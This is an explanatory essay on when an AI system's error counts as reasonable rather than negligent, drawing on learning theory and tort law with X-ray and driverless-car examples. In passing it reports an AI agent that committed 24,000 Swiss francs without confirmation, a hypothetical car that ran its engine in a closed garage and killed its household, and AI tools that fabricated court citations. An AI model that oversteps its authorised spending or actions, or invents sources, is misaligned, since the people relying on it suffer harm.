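# What makes an AI error reasonable rather than negligent

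## What it means to call a machine's error reasonable

Programs that learn from examples make mistakes, and some of those mistakes hurt people. Tort law, which decides when one person must compensate another for an injury, has long distinguished accidents that people cause despite taking care from those caused by carelessness, which it calls negligence. Learning theory, the mathematics of how well a program can predict from limited data, has results on which errors no program could avoid. Both fields bear on whether an AI error was reasonable, but they classify errors differently.

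In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses a model to sort chest X-rays into normal and abnormal. A lifelong smoker comes in with a cough and weight loss. The model marks his X-ray normal, no doctor looks at it, and nine months later a CT scan shows lung cancer. Current practice is close to this. According to *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026), one product already has European certification to report X-rays without abnormalities on its own, while British rules still require a human to sign every report.

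If a model misses a tumour when reading a coughing smoker's X-ray, the error alone doesn't establish fault, because it could have different causes. The tumour may have been too small to show on any X-ray. It may have shown clearly, so that a better model would have caught it. Or perhaps no model could have done better with that image, and the hospital should not have sent the patient home on the basis of one X-ray.

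### Learners, rules and losses

A learner is a program that takes in examples, called training data, and returns a rule for new cases. Here, the training data are X-rays labelled with the right answers. The learner picks its rule from a set that its designer fixed beforehand, called the hypothesis class. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) illustrates this with a newcomer to a Pacific island who wants to predict from colour and softness which papayas taste good. The newcomer might consider only rules that classify papayas as tasty if they fall inside a rectangle on a chart of colour against softness. If the tasty papayas form some other shape on the chart, none of these rules will be perfect, however many papayas the newcomer tastes.

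A loss is a number stating how bad an output is, given the truth: ℓ(y′, y) for answering y′ when the truth is y. The risk of a rule h is its average loss over the cases it will meet,

L(h) = E[ℓ(h(X), Y)],

where X is an X-ray, Y is the patient's true condition and E stands for the average over all future patients. The learner cannot compute this average, since it has no access to future patients. It can compute the average loss on its training data, and it looks for a rule that makes that number small. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David stress that the training data are the learner's only contact with the world, and sometimes they mislead. Suppose 70% of the island's papayas are tasty. Someone who tastes ten at random has about six chances in a million of finding all ten bad. That unlucky person will sensibly give up on papayas and will be wrong about 70% of them, without having done anything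 careless.

The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so risk is the error rate. This is a poor measure for chest X-rays. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a review of the evidence on such systems, puts the reported share of chest X-rays that show disease at 1% to 20%. At 1%, a model that calls every X-ray normal is right 99% of the time and misses every sick patient.

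Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, illustrates unequal losses with a fire alarm. The house is worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner and calling out the fire brigade costs 2,000. If the probability of fire is p, staying silent costs 3,000,000 × p on average and ringing costs 2,000 × (1 − p), so the alarm should ring whenever p exceeds roughly 1 in 1,500. At a 1% chance of fire, it should ring even though it will be wrong 99 times out of 100. By the same arithmetic, if missing a cancer is 200 times as bad as ordering a needless CT scan (an invented ratio), the X-ray model should flag any patient whose chance of cancer is above about half a percent. Clearing someone at 3% is then a bad decision, even though 97 in 100 such patients are healthy.

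The designer chooses the loss, and it may be a poor measure of harm to patients. *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Multi-Target Artificial Intelligence Service*, a study of AI on CT scans, sorts the system's errors by clinical significance: 20 major, 91 intermediate and 266 minor. All 20 major errors were missed findings, eight of them in the liver. Seventy of the minor errors were missed simple cysts under 5 mm. A bare error count gives a missed cyst and a missed liver lesion the same weight. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a wider range of errors, from a typo in a discharge note to a hundredfold overdose. Harm also depends on what happens after the error. If a radiologist had reread the smoker's X-ray that afternoon and spotted the tumour, the model's error would have been the same, but the patient would have lost only a few hours.

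### Unforeseeable relative to what?

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, counts a harmful output as a mistake if the system did not know that it would lead to harm the developer did not intend. In one of its examples, an AI system took a sarcastic remark for serious advice and suggested glue to keep the cheese on a pizza. In another, a medical system reads only the digital records, while doctors pass on key facts by word of mouth. Both systems lacked the relevant knowledge, but a better reader could have recognized the sarcasm from the text, whereas the medical system never received the spoken facts. Whether an error is reasonable therefore depends on whether the system could have known better, not just on what it knew. "Could have known" has a definite meaning only once we specify the information the system had, the models it could have represented,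 and the computation it could have used.

Information means the X-ray, whatever came with it, and the training data. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (Basar, Seker and colleagues, 2026) compared one product's X-ray readings with CT scans of 940 patients at four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria. Its main analysis did not count an abnormality found on CT as a miss if it left no reliable trace on the X-ray, and it treated every nodule under 6 mm this way. If the smoker's tumour measured 4 mm, his X-ray may have looked like a healthy man's, and lack of information excuses the model. The same study includes a 58-year-old woman whose X-ray showed a visible nodule in the left lung. The system marked a different abnormality and missed the nodule, and lack of information does not excuse that error. Across the 91 examinations with a visible nodule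 or mass, the system found 77%.

Two readers of the same X-ray can also have different information. Yoshida, Takamatsu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?*, tested three models on images from a Japanese screening programme. The doctors could look up a patient's earlier X-rays for 269,033 of the 320,329 examinations, while the models had only the current image. A model with only that image cannot detect a tumour that stands out only as a change since last year. Gaps in the training data matter too. A random set of 300,000 X-rays has about a 5% chance of containing no example of a condition that appears in one X-ray in 100,000, and the product that Basar and colleagues tested learned from a set not much larger than that.

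The hypothesis class excuses a different error. That product gives seven yes-or-no answers, one each for findings such as fracture, collapsed lung and nodule. An enlarged heart is not among the seven. Show the system a patient with an obviously enlarged heart and nothing else wrong, and the best possible output is seven times "no". More training data would not help, because every rule the learner could pick has only those seven answers to give. (Whoever reads seven times "no" as "this patient is well" makes a separate mistake.)

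Computation is the least intuitive of the three. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue that how much structure data contain depends on the observer's computing power. Their clearest example is a pseudorandom generator, a short program that stretches a secret number into a long string of digits. Anyone with the secret can predict every digit, but the output of a strong generator looks random to an observer who lacks the secret and has a realistic amount of computing time. For a somewhat artificial X-ray example, suppose an early cancer shows only as a particular relation among ten tiny regions in an image of 1,000 regions, and the only known way to find it is to try all of the roughly 2.6 × 10²³ combinations. At a billion per second, the search would take over eight million years. The evidence is in the image, and the hypothesis class may well contain a rule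 that uses it, but no hospital could have run the search. Computation can also be the limit during training, when the class contains a good rule but the learner has no feasible way to find it.

An error is avoidable if a learner with the same information, hypothesis class and computation could have answered correctly or abstained, passing the case to someone else. Taken alone, this test is very demanding. A model that abstains on every X-ray never wrongly clears anybody, so every false clearance counts as avoidable, even when the patient had the 4 mm tumour that left no trace.

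A reasonable error is one that remains after taking every precaution whose benefits outweigh its burdens, judged by what was available beforehand. Those burdens are large in practice. Nash and colleagues cite studies in which models tuned for unsupervised use caught more than 99% of abnormal X-rays but recognised only 28% to 67% of normal ones as normal. The other 33% to 72% of healthy patients would still need a radiologist or further tests. Yoshida and colleagues describe a 66-year-old man with a very faint nodule that the first doctor and two of the three models missed. The third model found it, but raised 0.147 false alarms per examination, against 0.081 and 0.065 for the other two models and 0.002 for the doctors. The evidence was evidently in the image, so lack of information does not excuse the two models' misses. Whether they were reasonable depends on how much the extra false alarms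 would burden a screening programme, which a detection rate alone does not measure.

### The system's error and its maker's conduct

Everything so far takes the system's limits as given, but people chose them. They decided that the model would get one image and no medical history, that seven findings were enough, and that no doctor would look at the X-rays it cleared. An output can be reasonable given these limits even if the makers and users were unreasonable in setting them, and the reverse is also possible.

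Suppose again that the smoker's tumour was invisible on the X-ray, so no model could have found it there. Nash and colleagues point out that a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even after a normal X-ray, and *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a review of studies comparing the two, concludes that a negative AI result cannot exclude significant disease by itself. A hospital that accepted the model's "normal" without considering further tests may therefore have been careless, even if the model's error was reasonable. Conversely, a model may miss a visible nodule that a better model would have caught, even though nobody was negligent. The maker may have tested the model thoroughly and published its miss rate, and the hospital may have had a radiologist check every image, but the radiologist missed the nodule too.

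In law, only people and firms can be negligent. A court asks whether they took reasonable care, roughly the care a prudent person would have taken in their place. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, describes negligence in American law as a test of human conduct in designing, testing, deploying and maintaining a system. English law is similar. The law firm Freshfields reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, in its legal statement of July 2026 on AI harms, reasoned that AI systems have no legal personality and cannot themselves be liable. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, has warned that this could leave "liability gaps", harms for which no person or company is liable, according to Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood?* (2025). Calling a model "negligent" is therefore an analogy, though it can be a useful one. Rane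 (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, proposes the law's standard as a target for researchers because the type of mistake a model makes arguably matters as well as the number. But a model that falls short of that target has not broken a legal duty, because models have no legal duties.

Keeping the questions apart also rules out the excuse that nobody could have predicted what the system would do. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) discusses lawyers who filed AI-fabricated material in court and then pleaded that the tool was a black box. It argues that fabrication is a foreseeable engineering risk and that the lawyer who signs the filing is responsible for it. A lawyer may be unable to predict which citation the tool will invent and still have every reason to expect that it will invent some. Choi similarly argues that, for developers, the exact way an injury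 comes about matters little if its general nature was foreseeable. The X-ray model's maker could have known that the model would clear some people with cancer, and roughly how many, even though it could not have identified the smoker in advance.

### Before and after the outcome

Whether an error is reasonable depends on what the system and the people around it could have known when the model gave its answer. This is an ex ante judgment, whereas an ex post judgment also uses the outcome. The two are hard to keep apart in radiology because old images stay on file. *Could it Be Diagnosed Earlier?*, a retrospective study of lung cancer, cites reports that more than half of newly diagnosed patients had detectable abnormalities on earlier images. Calling those abnormalities "detectable" is an ex post judgment. A radiologist who knows where the tumour grew will look at that spot on the old X-ray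 and may see a faint shadow, one of dozens that a reader at the time had no reason to single out. This is an example of what psychologists call hindsight bias.

Hindsight can affect even careful studies. The radiologists working with Basar and colleagues did not know the AI's answers when they decided which abnormalities were visible on the X-ray, but they did have the CT scan. Some nodules they judged reasonably identifiable may have been so only to someone who already knew where to look, in which case the 77% figure is a little unfair to the system. Yoshida and colleagues used cases that doctors had marked as suspicious during the original screening, before anyone had a diagnosis. This is much closer to an ex ante standard, but it leaves out cancers that both doctors missed.

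## The legal test of reasonable care, applied to machines

When someone sues over an accident, the court knows how it ended but must decide what the defendant should have done beforehand. According to *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026), an article on harm caused by autonomous AI agents, American courts split a negligence claim into five elements. The injured person must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant breached it, that an injury occurred, that the breach in fact caused the injury, and that the injury was not too remote from the breach (proximate cause). Without an injury there is no claim. Choi gives the example of a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody. The driver may get a ticket, but no one can sue for negligence. Likewise, a hospital that lets a badly tested model clear X-rays can't be sued for negligence until a patient is harmed.

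### Duty

A judge decides whether the defendant owed the plaintiff any duty of care. Choi considers this a non-issue in most cases, because modern courts recognise a general obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others. But Abungu, citing a 2011 survey of state law by Jonathan Cardi, reports that most state courts still consider foreseeability at this stage, and that many look closely at the plaintiff's particular injury. If the judge finds that nobody could have foreseen that injury, the case ends before a jury hears the evidence. Both accounts may be right, because a surgeon plainly owes a patient care, while a company whose software reached the patient through two other firms has more room to argue that it does not.

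Some states no longer consider foreseeability when deciding whether a defendant owed a duty of care. New Mexico made this change in 2014, and its jurors consider foreseeability when deciding whether the defendant breached that duty. The New Mexico Supreme Court's *Negligence (of all persons); definition* (2025), a standard jury instruction, defines a negligent act as one that a reasonably prudent person "would foresee as involving an unreasonable risk of injury" and would not do.

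### Breach and the price of a precaution

To decide whether the defendant breached the duty, jurors imagine a careful person in the defendant's place. New Jersey Courts tell them that this person is neither the most cautious nor unusually bold. Under the Massachusetts instruction, *General Negligence*, they consider what a reasonably careful person or company would have done. Neither description helps a company much in deciding how much checking is enough.

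The best-known attempt to be more definite is Judge Learned Hand's opinion in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a federal appeal about a sunken barge. In January 1944, the *Anna C* lay at a Manhattan pier with five other barges tied outside it. Two men from a tug adjusted its mooring lines badly, all six barges drifted off, and a tanker's propeller made a hole in the *Anna C*'s hull. Its attendant, the bargee, had been ashore for 21 hours without a good excuse. Two tugs with pumps could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak, and it sank.

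Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless in leaving her unattended. He reasoned that a vessel owner's duty depends on the probability P that the vessel will break away, the loss L if she does, and the burden B of adequate precautions. An owner who omits the precautions is liable if

B < P × L.

Suppose a second reading by a radiologist costs 200 per X-ray, and without it there is a 0.1% chance of an error that causes a loss of 500,000. The expected loss is 0.001 × 500,000 = 500. That is more than 200, so the hospital has a duty to its patients to provide the second reading.

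This assumes that the check catches every error. If it catches 80%, it saves 400 per case and is still worth buying; below 40%, it is not. Over 10,000 cases, the 80% check costs 2 million and prevents eight of the ten expected injuries, a saving of 4 million. Another check just as good would cost a further 2 million and prevent 1.6 of the remaining two injuries, a saving of only 800,000. By Hand's formula, the hospital should buy the first check and not the second, and the two injuries per 10,000 that remain come from reasonable errors. (The fire-alarm calculation weighed similar costs to choose a single output. Here they determine how much care people should take.)

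Hand was tentative about the algebra, writing that "possibly it serves to bring this notion into relief", and he never assigned numbers to its terms. The court held only that the owner should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours in a busy wartime harbour, unless the bargee had an excuse for being absent.

Real numbers are often hard to get. In the example, even a perfect check is worth less than 200 if the probability of harm, P, is below 1 in 2,500. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, a maker who tests the model on 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of seeing no harmful errors, and might honestly conclude that the check is a waste of money. How much testing to do before relying on an estimate of P is therefore also a question of reasonable care.

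Other critics object to weighing costs against benefits. Abungu cites Gregory Keating, who argues that physical injury is special because it disables a person's capacity to act, and that people should prevent it as far as reasonably possible, even where a cost-benefit test would let them stop earlier. On this view, a hospital that could afford the second check should probably buy it. But a hospital with a fixed budget would have to take the 2 million from other patients' care, which might physically harm some of them.

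The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, keeps Hand's variables but doesn't require multiplying them. It lists the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity and the burden of precautions as the primary factors in deciding whether someone took reasonable care under all the circumstances. Industry custom can matter but isn't decisive. Hand's opinion recounts an 1843 case in which a judge held a schooner liable for breaking loose in a gale with nobody aboard, although leaving ships unattended was the custom in that harbour. Choi warns AI developers that following industry standards won't protect them if the whole industry lags behind.

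However, Choi also suggests that a standard based on custom might suit AI better while methods are changing fast. Doctors already work under such a standard. They are liable for departing from established practice, which includes the practice of a minority school of medicine. The drawback is that an industry whose members are all careless in the same way mostly escapes liability.

### Acting to the best of one's judgment

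According to Rane, the defendant in the English case of *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), Menlove, built a haystack at the edge of his land. His neighbour repeatedly warned him that it might catch fire, but he said he would chance it. The haystack caught fire and the neighbour's property burned down. Justia's online report of the case records Menlove's defence that he had acted "bona fide to the best of his judgment" and should not have to pay for "the misfortune of not possessing the highest order of intelligence". The court rejected this defence. Jurors had to compare him with a person of ordinary prudence, whatever his own abilities, which lawyers call an objective standard.

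Menlove's plea that he had used his best judgment resembles the learning-theory test for an avoidable error, which takes the learner's limits as given. If an X-ray model can report only seven findings, and an enlarged heart is not among them, its failure to report one is unavoidable under that test. A court would not accept this alone as a defense for the maker, because a prudent maker might have built a model that could also report an enlarged heart.

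Rane argues that since a pattern of erratic behaviour does not excuse a person, it should not excuse an AI model or its human handlers either. Menlove's case fits the handlers well, because he had been told about the danger and a company that knows its model sometimes fabricates facts has been warned too. It fits the model less well, because Menlove could have taken advice and a deployed model may have no way to. Anyone who wants to judge the machine itself, as the law professor Mihailis Diamantis has proposed, also needs to say what to compare it with.

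Choi describes the standard for developers as that of a "reasonably prudent AI modeler", which would apply equally to unpaid hobbyists and paid experts. Not knowing a commonly used technique would be no excuse, but developers would not have to adopt cutting-edge research until it was well established in practice.

An objective standard also makes it less important that nobody can see inside the model. Abraham and Sharkey point out in *Untangling AI Liability* (2026) that a court can judge whether a defendant behaved reasonably without knowing anyone's state of mind or how the AI reached its decision. This helps a court decide breach, but it helps less with causation, where the plaintiff has to show that better conduct would have prevented the harm.

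### Causation

The bargee's absence from the *Anna C* was a cause of her sinking but not of the collision, and this affected how much her owner recovered. The court found that the bargee could not have stopped the barge from drifting, since the men adjusting the lines would have ignored him, so the owner recovered all the damages for the collision. But a bargee on board would have found the leak and called for the pumps, so the owner had to bear a third of the damages for the sinking.

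Choi expects developers to argue that additional safety measures would not have prevented the injury. If the smoker's tumour left no trace on his X-ray, for example, no amount of testing would have produced a model that could detect it, so a maker who skipped half the planned tests did not delay his diagnosis by doing so. The hospital's failure to order a CT scan may well have delayed it.

### Must anyone have foreseen the mechanism?

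A defendant whose carelessness caused harm can still escape liability if the harm was too remote. Abungu quotes one court's test, which is whether the injury was "of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk". This test is hard to apply because a court can make any accident seem foreseeable by describing it vaguely enough, or unforeseeable by describing it in enough detail.

Rane discusses the "flaming rat case", *United Novelty Co. v. Daniels* (1949). A company had a young man clean coin-operated machines with petrol in a room with a lit heater. A rat ran out of a machine with petrol in its fur, caught fire at the heater and ran back into the machine, which exploded. The court held the company liable even though nobody could have foreseen the rat, because an explosion is what one should expect from petrol near a flame. Abungu notes, however, that claims sometimes fail because the harm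 came about through an unexpected chain of events.

Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, similarly distinguishes a surprising decision from a surprising kind of harm. In 2016 the Go-playing program AlphaGo made a move so strange that one expert took it for a mistake, but it was still a move in the game. Calling in a bomb threat to avoid losing would have caused a surprising kind of harm. Errors by a diagnostic tool resemble the strange move. Perhaps nobody can explain why the tool misdiagnosed a particular patient, but the harm is the ordinary harm of misdiagnosis, and the victim is a patient.

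Selbst nevertheless argues that a doctor who cannot tell a wrong output from a right one cannot avoid the error by taking more care. If using the tool was reasonable, a court can only hold the doctor liable for every error or for none. This dilemma arises only when no general precautions are left to take, so it is real for a doctor with one image and nothing else to go on, but less of a problem for a hospital. The owner of the *Anna C* could not have known on which day the barge would drift, but he could have kept a man aboard. Similarly, a hospital that knows roughly how often its model misses tumours can pay for second readings, or send smokers with a cough for a CT scan whatever the model's output.

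Selbst was writing about tools that each did one job, but suggested that a system able to do anything might paradoxically widen what counts as foreseeable. This has become a practical question with the arrival of general-purpose agents.

### Opacity as a choice

Several scholars would require only that the general risk was foreseeable. According to Abungu, Gabriel Weil wants courts to hold developers liable at the proximate-cause stage if they could reasonably have anticipated that risk, even if they could not have anticipated the specific harm. Maarten Herbosch similarly thinks it is enough that a reasonable developer or user could have foreseen the category of harm, so he thinks negligence law should be refined rather than replaced.

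Abungu adds that developers in particular should not benefit from their systems' unpredictability, because they chose it. Engineers routinely define a component by its inputs, outputs and the relation between them, and leave everything else out. The designer of a coffee machine, for example, specifies that water and beans go in and coffee comes out, and ignores where the beans come from. Abungu calls decisions of this kind "abstraction choices". Developers of modern AI specify a measure of success and let training find whatever internal rules score well on it. They could have used small decision trees or hand-written rules, which people can read, but these are usually less accurate. They could also have fixed more of an agent's behaviour in advance instead of rewarding good results. Since they benefit from making the system opaque and autonomous, they should not be able to use those properties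 as a defence when it injures someone.

Abungu responds to the objection that AI is unpredictable by nature by arguing that less narrowly technical design choices could significantly reduce the problem. Abungu also argues that companies treat interpretability as secondary to performance, even if they spend heavily on it. An industry-wide practice of building opaque models is only a custom and does not by itself establish reasonable care.

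Abungu's argument shows that developers knew they were giving up some predictability. Whether they were wrong to do so depends on how well the alternative would have worked. A readable decision tree that missed twice as many tumours would be a poor precaution, and patients would bear the harm. Even a readable model can make errors that are not foreseeable. Selbst describes one that rated pneumonia patients with asthma at lower risk of death, probably because they had received faster care. Doctors could see that the link made no medical sense, but Selbst suggests that they would not have known what to think if the model had linked pneumonia to skin cancer instead. Abungu's argument is therefore better at showing that developers owe a duty than at showing that they breached it.

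In states where judges examine foreseeability in detail at the duty stage, Abungu would have them instead treat any personal injury from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of a developer's autonomous agent as one broad category of foreseeable harm. In Abungu's example, a hospital agent that schedules operations wrongly moves a critical heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. Under the detailed approach, the developer could argue that nobody could have anticipated this interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data, and might win without a trial. Under the broad category, the case would go to a jury, which would still have to find a breach and proximate cause.

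One objection is that a category this broad makes everything foreseeable, and at the duty stage it more or less does. Misuse, misalignment and malfunction cover nearly every way an agent could hurt someone, so the only real limit left is the restriction to personal injury. Abungu accepts this because the later stages determine which claims succeed, though developers would have to defend more cases as a result.

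A category of harm as broad as "AI may injure people" would be useless at the breach stage, because a developer who knows only that can do little except keep the AI off the market. A company that knows petrol can explode near a flame, by contrast, can clean its machines with something else. Hand's formula suggests that the category need only be narrow enough that some particular precaution would have reduced the risk.

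In a hypothetical by Ryan Calo, which Selbst discusses, a hybrid car with freedom to experiment learns that it uses less fuel if it starts the day with a full battery. It therefore runs its engine overnight in the garage, and the household dies of carbon monoxide poisoning. The designers say they never imagined such a thing. The reason for running the engine was new, but people have long known the danger of doing so in a closed garage, and designers who let a car start its own engine could have blocked it from starting there.

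### The "Reasonable Agent"

Even a well-chosen category of harm doesn't settle who should pay when several people had some control. Yao (2026) makes this point in *Acting with AI* and proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard for developers. In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao compares the man, who had chosen the goal but not the means, to someone who hires an independent contractor and is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. Responsibility would then tend to fall on whoever let the agent make financial commitments without a spending cap or a request for confirmation.

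Yao's standard has four parts. An agent should describe any high-risk action and get the user's confirmation before taking it. It should show its sources and its uncertainty when someone might rely on its advice. During long tasks, it should check that it is still pursuing the user's goal. The developer or deployer should keep logs that reveal tampering. The standard applies to the people who design the agent rather than to the agent itself. Courts could apply it fairly easily, since finding out whether a product has a confirmation step takes less expertise than judging an output.

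Yao would treat a system with these features as meeting the standard of reasonable care, but it could still make errors that ordinary testing would have revealed. Yao also concedes that users may get used to clicking through confirmations, and that nobody has yet tested the framework against court outcomes. The list seems more useful as a minimum than as a full account of care. The Davos case is also awkward for negligence law, because the man lost only money, and Choi notes that courts often dismiss claims for purely economic loss.

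Yao reports that California's AB 316 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing, as a standalone defence, that the system acted autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care.

### Liability without fault

The European Union's Product Liability Directive of 2024 makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products, including software and AI, whether or not the manufacturers were careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date.

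The directive keeps one excuse that resembles foreseeability, often called the state-of-the-art or development-risk defence. A manufacturer escapes liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge, either when the product reached the market or while it remained under the manufacturer's control. Member states may withdraw this defence for some kinds of product. The defence is stricter than Choi's standard for developers because it is judged against the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. An obscure paper describing a failure could defeat it even if a careful engineer would not have read the paper. A manufacturer who keeps control of a model after release, for example by updating it, cannot rely only on what people knew at release.

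The defence is also little use against errors whose frequency the maker has already measured. Basar and colleagues tested a product that misses some visible nodules. Its maker could hardly claim that this was undiscoverable, and would have to argue that missing some nodules is not a defect.

Under pure strict liability, developers are liable for harm regardless of how much care they took. Choi argues that this works well if developers know how to prevent harm cheaply, because it gives them a reason to use what they know. If they don't know, it only penalizes them. Abraham and Sharkey expect that no single rule will suit every use of AI, and would apply negligence in some settings and product or strict liability in others.

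Switching from negligence to strict liability might change very little about how the hospital with the 200-per-case check reads X-rays. Even if it had to pay for every injury, it would save money by buying the first check and lose money by buying the second. The two remaining injuries in every 10,000 cases would still cause a loss of a million, which the hospital bears under strict liability but the patients bear under negligence, because the errors were reasonable. Selbst worries that AI may reduce the number of people injured while leaving those who are still injured with nobody to sue.

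## Comparing a machine with a careful human or another machine

An engineer who wants to test a system against a careful person has to put a number on that person's performance, whereas jurors can imagine a careful person without being so exact. Getting the number requires choosing a comparator, the person or system whose performance sets the standard of care. In an invented example, a model misses 16 of every 100 lung nodules visible on an X-ray, while the average radiologist misses 25, a careful and unhurried one 18, a rival product 14 and a chest specialist 10. The model meets the standard if the comparator is the average or the careful radiologist, but falls short if it is the rival product or the specialist.

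Legal scholars have suggested several comparators, and *AI Malpractice* (Choi, 2024) collects some of them. Ryan Abbott would treat an AI like a person and compare its act, rather than its design, with what an ordinary reasonable person would do. Mark Geistfeld suggests that there should be no liability if an autonomous vehicle is at least twice as safe as human drivers. Bryant Walker Smith expects product liability cases to turn on whether a human driver or a comparable automated system could have done better in the same circumstances. Choi objects that all such comparisons treat the system as a sealed object and neglect the people who chose its learning algorithm and training data, whereas a standard based on professional custom would compare those people with their peers.

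### Diamantis's hybrid standard

In *Reasonable AI*, Diamantis (2025) proposes comparing an algorithm with humans and other algorithms combined. An algorithm would be negligent if its injury rate exceeded the combined rate for all actors, human and AI, doing the same kind of thing. Diamantis argues that humans alone set too low a standard for tasks at which AI can and should outperform them, and that many fields have too few algorithms to provide a meaningful baseline on their own.

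Suppose human drivers have 1.0 injury crash per million miles over 900 million miles, and AI drivers have 0.6 over 100 million. Together they have 900 + 60 = 960 crashes in 1,000 million miles, so the bar, which is the average rate, is 0.96. A new system with a rate of 0.7 passes easily. If AI drove the 900 million miles and humans the 100 million, there would be 100 + 540 = 640 crashes and the bar would fall to 0.64. The new system would then be negligent, although it would still crash 30% less often than humans do.

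Diamantis counts it as an advantage that the standard rises as algorithms improve and spread. Another claimed advantage is that firms would have a reason to release all and only the algorithms that make us safer overall. Whether that is true depends on whose driving the new system replaces. If the 0.7 system in the second scenario replaces an equal proportion of everyone's driving, it adds crashes, because that driving averages 0.64 crashes per million miles. If it replaces only human driving, it prevents 0.3 crashes per million miles, but the standard discourages its maker from releasing it.

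A pooled average can also be too lenient. When a single AI system shares the road with humans, the pooled rate lies between its rate and theirs, so the system passes if it is even slightly better than humans, even if its maker left out an inexpensive improvement. At the other extreme, if humans stopped driving and two systems with rates of 0.5 and 0.6 split the miles equally, the standard would be 0.55 and the second system would be negligent, because somebody is always worse than average unless everyone performs identically. Ordinary negligence law doesn't have this problem, because its careful person is not an average.

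New systems also have short records. A system with a true rate of 0.7 crashes per million miles would average 3.5 crashes over its first 5 million miles, but it has about a 27% chance of five or more, which would put its measured rate at 1.0 or higher and fail it in both scenarios. "The same kind of thing" also needs a careful definition, because a fleet that stays off motorways and parks when it snows will look better than it should beside humans who drive in all conditions.

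### A good record and a single error

An average crash rate can't settle whether anyone was at fault in a particular crash, which is what someone who sues over it wants to know. In the first scenario, the AI drivers had 60 crashes, 36 fewer than the bar allows. Perhaps no attentive driver could have prevented 45 of them, while in the other 15 the car ran a red light for no apparent reason. Under the hybrid standard, none of the 60 victims can show negligence. Yet a human driver who runs a red light and hits someone is negligent even with a clean thirty-year record. Conversely, a system with a terrible record is not at fault when another car rear-ends it at a stop sign.

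The average is relevant because a maker releases one piece of software, and if that release prevented 36 crashes, it was probably reasonable. But makers make other decisions too. If a cheap change would have prevented the 15 red-light crashes, leaving it out was careless by Hand's formula, regardless of the total.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has a problem of this kind with school buses. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) describes 19 violations that the Austin school district documented, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 and said it had installed the fix in every affected car by mid-November. Most of the incidents happened after that, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US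 vehicle safety regulator. In November 2026, NHTSA began reviewing whether the fix was adequate. A test that counts injuries would miss this pattern until a car hit a child, and even then a low crash rate elsewhere could hide it.

Smith's question applies to a single crash and would catch such errors. It is also harder on makers, because a system that crashes far less often than people will probably still make some errors that no careful person would. Its maker would pay for those errors and get no credit for the crashes the system avoided. That seems acceptable, since a surgeon sued over a careless operation gets no credit for having saved hundreds of other patients.

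### The careful and competent driver

Driving has the most developed standards of comparison for single events. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles for self-driving vehicles, with the aim that these vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The phrase resembles the test in British criminal law, under which driving is careless if it is worse than would be expected of a competent and careful driver. The Act doesn't put a number on this standard, but it is higher than that of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or texting.

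Nobody can look up the crash rate of careful drivers. Estimating it by subtracting the effect of bad habits from the crash rate of all drivers can mislead, as Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues explain in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, a Waymo study first released in 2022. They cite research which found that drivers who were not using their phones were more likely to do other distracting things, so getting rid of phones would prevent fewer crashes than expected.

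Waymo's researchers instead built a model of how a careful driver reacts. They call it NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on the conflict", where a conflict is a situation that calls for urgent braking or swerving. The modeled driver is never drunk or tired and never looks away. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that no human is this consistent, so the model is a stricter standard than a real careful driver, at least in attention.

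The simplest way to model a reaction is to give every driver the same fixed delay, as a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping does. But the delay depends heavily on the situation, and *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) points out that real traffic often offers no clear moment at which to start the clock. NIEON starts it at the first surprising evidence. For example, a driver following another car assumes that it will keep moving. Analysts mark the time T₁ at which its behaviour first conflicts with that assumption, and the time T₂ at which the surprising event ends. The difference is called the ramp-up time, and

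response time = a + b × (T₂ − T₁).

The researchers find a and b by fitting a line to the responses of real drivers who had their eyes on the road. With invented values of 0.6 seconds for a and 0.5 for b, the response would take 0.7 seconds for a ramp-up of 0.2 seconds, and 1.6 seconds for a ramp-up of two seconds. NIEON then brakes at up to 8.3 metres per second squared, about 85% of the acceleration due to gravity, and may also swerve.

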